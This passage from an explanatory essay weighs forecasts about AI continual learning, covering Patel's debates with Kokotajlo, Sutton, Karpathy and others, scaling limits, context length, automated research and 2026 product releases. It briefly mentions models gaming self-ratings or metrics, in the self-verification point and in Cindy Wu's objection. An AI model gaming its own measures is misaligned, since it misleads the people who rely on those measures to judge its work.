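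One is robust self-verification, the ability to judge your own work correctly even while training to score well on that judgement. If a model overrates drafts that sound confident and trains on its own ratings, its drafts will sound more and more confident. The other is sample efficiency, which matters most when feedback is rare. Greenblatt said AIs were improving at both. He expected them to make up for poor sample efficiency by building their own practice environments, using a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and learning a skill once for use in many places.

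He also explained why he didn't expect AIs to match the best human learners soon. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ before long, about 3,300 times as many. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a top human expert, using the same amount of computing, runs of that size would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems. So AIs must either learn less from each example or use far more computing on it.

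If the gap is one of degree, tests should show it shrinking with each generation of models. In the text games described earlier, scores rose much more from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 than improvement with practice did. That fits slow progress in learning and faster progress in general ability, though this compares only one pair of models.

### Calls for a new way to learn

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on Patel's podcast. He wants new ideas because scaling has already gone so far. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field spent 2012 to 2020 on research and 2020 to 2025 on scaling, and is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working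 soon. Both could be right, since scaling might keep producing better models that still don't learn on the job.

Scaling also has a time limit. Patel wrote in June 2025 that the computing used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and that the supply of chips, power and money couldn't sustain this past 2030. In December he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total computing for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to give a gain similar to that from one new GPT generation. At fourfold a year, that would take ten years ($4^{10}\approx10^6$). Reinforcement learning could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of each company's computing, but that share is limited.

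Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects to the training method itself. In an October 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he pointed to models' cognitive deficits and the limits of reinforcement learning, and expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. The episode's description summarizes his view of reinforcement learning as "terrible (but everything else is much worse)".

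Rich Sutton goes further than either. He helped found reinforcement learning, and his essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use a lot of computing power usually beat designs modelled on human thinking. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started Oak Lab to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning from its own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

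Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulated world leaves out most of the real one.

A small example shows why an agent with limited room might need to keep learning. Suppose it can store only one number, which it uses to predict the next day's outcome. The outcome is 1 for ten days, then 0 for ten days, and so on. The best fixed number is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every day. Now let the agent move its number halfway towards each day's outcome. On the first day after a change it is wrong by about 1, then by 0.5, then by 0.25, and its average squared error over the ten days is

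$$\tfrac{1}{10}\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)\approx0.13.$$

Continuing to learn roughly halves the error, even though the agent forgets each phase while learning the next. An agent that could store two numbers and recognise the phase would make no errors and need no further learning. Sutton and Javed hypothesise that real agents, like the first agent, always have too little memory to store all they need.

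The example doesn't settle whether the learning has to happen in the weights, however. A program with a fixed rule that records each outcome and predicts the same for the next day is wrong only once every ten days, so its average error is 0.10. The agent has to update something it carries with it, and notes might be enough. Sutton and Javed could reply that space for notes is limited too, and that a frozen model would interpret them using knowledge that slowly goes out of date.

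They also say that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used units. But Dohare and colleagues, who introduced the method, acknowledged that it doesn't address forgetting.

### Which skills can an AI practise?

In June 2026, Patel gave his own account of what scaling can't achieve in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He wrote that AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will produce a general problem-solver. To test this idea, he asked why agents had improved so much more slowly at using computers than at writing code, when a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website.

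He accepts that models see less visual data in pre-training and that video fills the context window quickly, but he puts more weight on what he calls "grindability". A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature at once. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. The developer must first build a copy of the site that behaves identically every time, which took a lot of human labour.

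Practice on this scale is necessary because models learn so little from each attempt. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, also June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which learn hundreds of languages and professions at once, but his figures for single tasks avoid this problem. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

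Some work, such as arguing a court case, running an election campaign or founding a company, can't be repeated a thousand times with one decision changed each time. The result may take years, and a single result doesn't show which decision produced it. Patel's example is Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign in Texas. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether a model trained endlessly on simulated tasks would give better advice than Johnson's own instincts.

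Karpathy had set out nearly the same conditions in November 2025. As Simon Willison's blog (2025) quotes him, an AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, so that it can start again, make many attempts and get a score automatically. Jason Wei's blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes a related rule, that AI will solve the tasks that are easy to check. Wei supports it with the record of benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and have been solved. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore doesn't show how AI performs on work that is hard to check, and it gives little support to either the optimists or Patel.

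Other evidence fits his argument. Agents in *AlphaEval* did much better where the criteria were measurable. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026) says that a great deal of effort to make reinforcement learning carry over to work that is harder to check had not produced large gains. It adds that models still showed worse judgement than an intern in parts of software engineering, the field they had practised most.

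Yet the range of replayable work is growing. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AIs can write faithful copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail, and coding, the skill this requires, is improving fastest. Models also became much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people rather than programs judge the results. Their skills may carry over to such projects, or developers may have paid experts for examples of them, and the scores don't show which.

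### Lessons that customers share

A developer might also do without simulators by learning from many customers at once. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically during 2027, suggested this in reply to Patel's December essay. He proposed judging all the copies of a model together. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies working at once could still learn it sooner.

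Suppose an assistant needs 10,000 corrections to learn to edit video well, and each client gives it five a day. One copy with one client would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years. A thousand copies, each with its own client, would need two days. But the pooled corrections would teach it what the clients have in common, and Patel wants an editor who knows his channel.

Patel gives a better example of a local lesson in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work included deciding from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that image classification was easy to train. Patel agreed that it was possible, but argued that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and nobody will build a separate training process for each laboratory and each small task. He also expects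 diminishing returns from pooling lessons. The first thousand consulting agents would learn a great deal, and the next thousand much less.

The scenario's author conceded that the method cannot teach some skills, since no company can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. He and Patel roughly agree on where the limit is but disagree about how much of the economy lies past it. Bookkeeping seems to support the author's view, because thousands of firms close their accounts every month in similar ways, while editing one person's podcast seems to support Patel's. Pooling also requires customers to let a developer train on their work, which many have reason to refuse.

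### Could a longer context do the job?

Patel also gave a fair account of the opposing view. On that view, a model may need a million times more data than a person during training, but the developer pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If the context window could hold six months of work experience, the model might never need to change its weights.

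Six months of words come to about 12 million tokens by the estimate given earlier, against windows of about a million. Windows may grow, but the memory they need grows too. For every token in its context, a model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again, a store known as the KV cache. Suppose each token takes 70 kilobytes. Then one worker's six months would need

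$$12\times10^{6}\times70\times10^{3}=8.4\times10^{11}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 840 gigabytes. The 700 billion weights of DeepSeek V3 take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, and all of its users share them. A six-month context could thus need as much memory as a private copy of the model. More compact designs would reduce this, and Patel acknowledges that engineers have already made big savings. He still thinks that a store that grows with every day's work can't be scaled indefinitely, and he notes that people compress what they learn, which seems to help them generalise.

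Models also tend to get worse as their context fills. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, and asked how such a model could go from office exercises to building a company. He admitted he might be reading too much into the remark. Amodei could equally have meant an ordinary engineering mismatch that training on longer contexts would correct. But training on six-month contexts requires six-month tasks that the developer can replay many times, and Patel says such tasks are missing.

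Scaffolding saves only selected information, and the selection is often poor. Pathways AI says continual learning in current products consists entirely of text files that software adds to the model's input, and complains that Claude's memory feature would connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Long contexts and notes clearly help in short tests, but nobody has yet shown that they let an agent work effectively for anything as long as six months at one firm.

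Patel's last argument is that AI companies are wasting a chance to improve their models, because 30 to 50% of their computing goes to serving users and the models learn nothing from it. This is somewhat exaggerated, since developers use some customer feedback to train their next models, and Cursor does so every few hours. Still, most of the information a model gathers about a particular workplace is never stored in its weights.

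### Leaving it to automated researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Patel in June 2025 that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. Patel gave even odds that AIs would learn on the job as humans do by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo reasoned that research on algorithms will speed up once AIs write code better than any person, so an advance that seems to belong in 2032 may come later in the year they reach that level.

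In December, Patel called this "super implausible". People had been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't believe automated researchers would find it while they lacked the basic learning abilities of a child. The scenario's author replied that these researchers only had to speed up the usual process, and that if five to fifteen years of work remained, fast enough research could finish it in one to three.

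By November 2026 Patel had largely changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him, as AIs had gone in about three years from doing sums unreliably to solving open problems. He thinks AI research suits them even better than mathematics, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and an experiment can test that.

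He still holds to his diagnosis. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics "but it can't be my video editor". He now argues that narrow skill at AI research could supply the missing general abilities.

In the same episode, Patel discussed an objection from Cindy Wu, who had written on X that most of the work is turning fuzzy ideas into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That test takes hours, but testing whether an AI editor understands a channel after six months takes six months, so Patel's own argument about replay applies to this research too. Automated researchers would have to rely on shorter tests and hope that success on them carries over to real jobs.

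The evidence that research is already speeding up is also hard to check. METR placed four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, measured on well-specified tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary, from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

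Progress on real work inside other companies looks slower. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts the mechanism. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that better AIs will keep multiplying the value of a fixed pool of computing and data, by many orders of magnitude within three years. Kokotajlo, who put the chance above half, expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AIs do all the research. He thinks AIs would then learn flexibly from any sort of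 experience.

In December 2025 Patel guessed that human-level continual learning might need five to ten more years. If the pace of work doubled a year later and stayed at that level, the remaining four to nine years of work would take two to four and a half. Human-level continual learning would then arrive between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031, with Kokotajlo's original date at the early end of that range. This calculation assumes that work on continual learning speeds up as much as work on well-specified tests, and Naam's data give a reason to doubt that.

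### What companies released in 2026

Of the several releases that bear on the forecasts, the closest to learning on the job came from Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees that raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory has opened its platform to the public. A customer takes an open model, connects the platform to its work software and collects data on the model's performance, and the system then retrains the model automatically. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, uses the platform for contract analysis, and the finance start-up Rogo uses it to value companies. Inc. Russia gives no figures for how much the models improve or forget.

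Thinking Machines, another start-up, has published a recipe for the same purpose. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the developer fine-tunes a model on new material, then trains it to imitate its earlier version where fine-tuning has erased old behaviour. The company presents this as a way for deployed models to go on learning. Engram, founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, giving it the kind of knowledge of a company that an employee has after several years. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents this as the founders' contrarian bet, so it is best read as an aim.

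Meta took the other route with Muse Wonder, released on 12 October. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, reports that its "active memory" carries information about a user across "days, weeks, months", but mentions no change to the model's weights. Google's work on sleep, published later that month, does change weights but is still research.

### Scoring the forecasts

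The table gives each forecast's status in early December 2026. Douglas and Bricken are the Anthropic researchers Patel answered in his first essay.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | In every kind of office job, AI picks up the work "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 2032, even odds | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does his small firm's taxes "end-to-end", as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028, even odds | Open |
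| Douglas and Bricken, 2025 | A user can tell an AI, "Go do my taxes" | End of 2026 | Open for a few weeks |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Flexible online learning: "I'm at 50% by end of 2028" | End of 2028 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, as Kokotajlo summarised it | "A janky unprincipled solution", with weekly fine-tuning runs that increasingly use data from real work | Early 2027 | Open |
| Lambert, August 2025 | Models' grasp of context will "already start to appear magical" | February 2027 | Too vague |
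| Karpathy, October 2025 | General intelligence is "still a decade away" | About 2035 | Open |
| Douglas | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 | Too vague |
| Patel, December 2025 | "Labs will probably release something next year which they call continual learning" | 2026 | Met if start-ups count |
| Patel, December 2025 | "human level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
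| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research, "slightly more likely than not" | 2027 | Open |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median date for full automation | 2040 | Open |

Douglas's forecast is the hardest to score because he didn't say whose standard the solution had to meet. It would fail by Patel's, since Patel said in late November that the best models couldn't do his editor's job, but a company satisfied with Trajectory's retraining might call it a success.

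Patel's forecast about 2026 was modest. When he made it on 2 December 2025, he wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that continual learning would probably arrive in stages, as in-context learning had since GPT-3, and that the first product would be progress but fall well short of human ability. Trajectory fits that description. If "labs" means only the three or four companies with the leading models, the forecast can't be settled until the end of the month, though Meta's memory feature and Google's research come close to meeting it.

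The mechanism in *AI 2027* already exists on a smaller scale. Cursor retrains its coding tool, Composer, on users' sessions more often than the weekly retraining in the scenario, which is about a leading laboratory's main model. The scenario's timing is less certain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% by July. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, so at 75% of the predicted pace, a step it placed 21 months later, in early 2027, would slip to about August 2027. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

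Patel's 2032 forecast is still open, but his latest one implies an earlier date. He now expects an AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and it would presumably learn a new workplace as they do. Kokotajlo also shortened his forecast that month. In August he had put even odds on AIs replacing all of a company's human researchers before 2029, and by 10 November he thought it likely in 2027. Both men cite the METR report on Anthropic, so their shifts rest partly on the same evidence, most of which is still secret.
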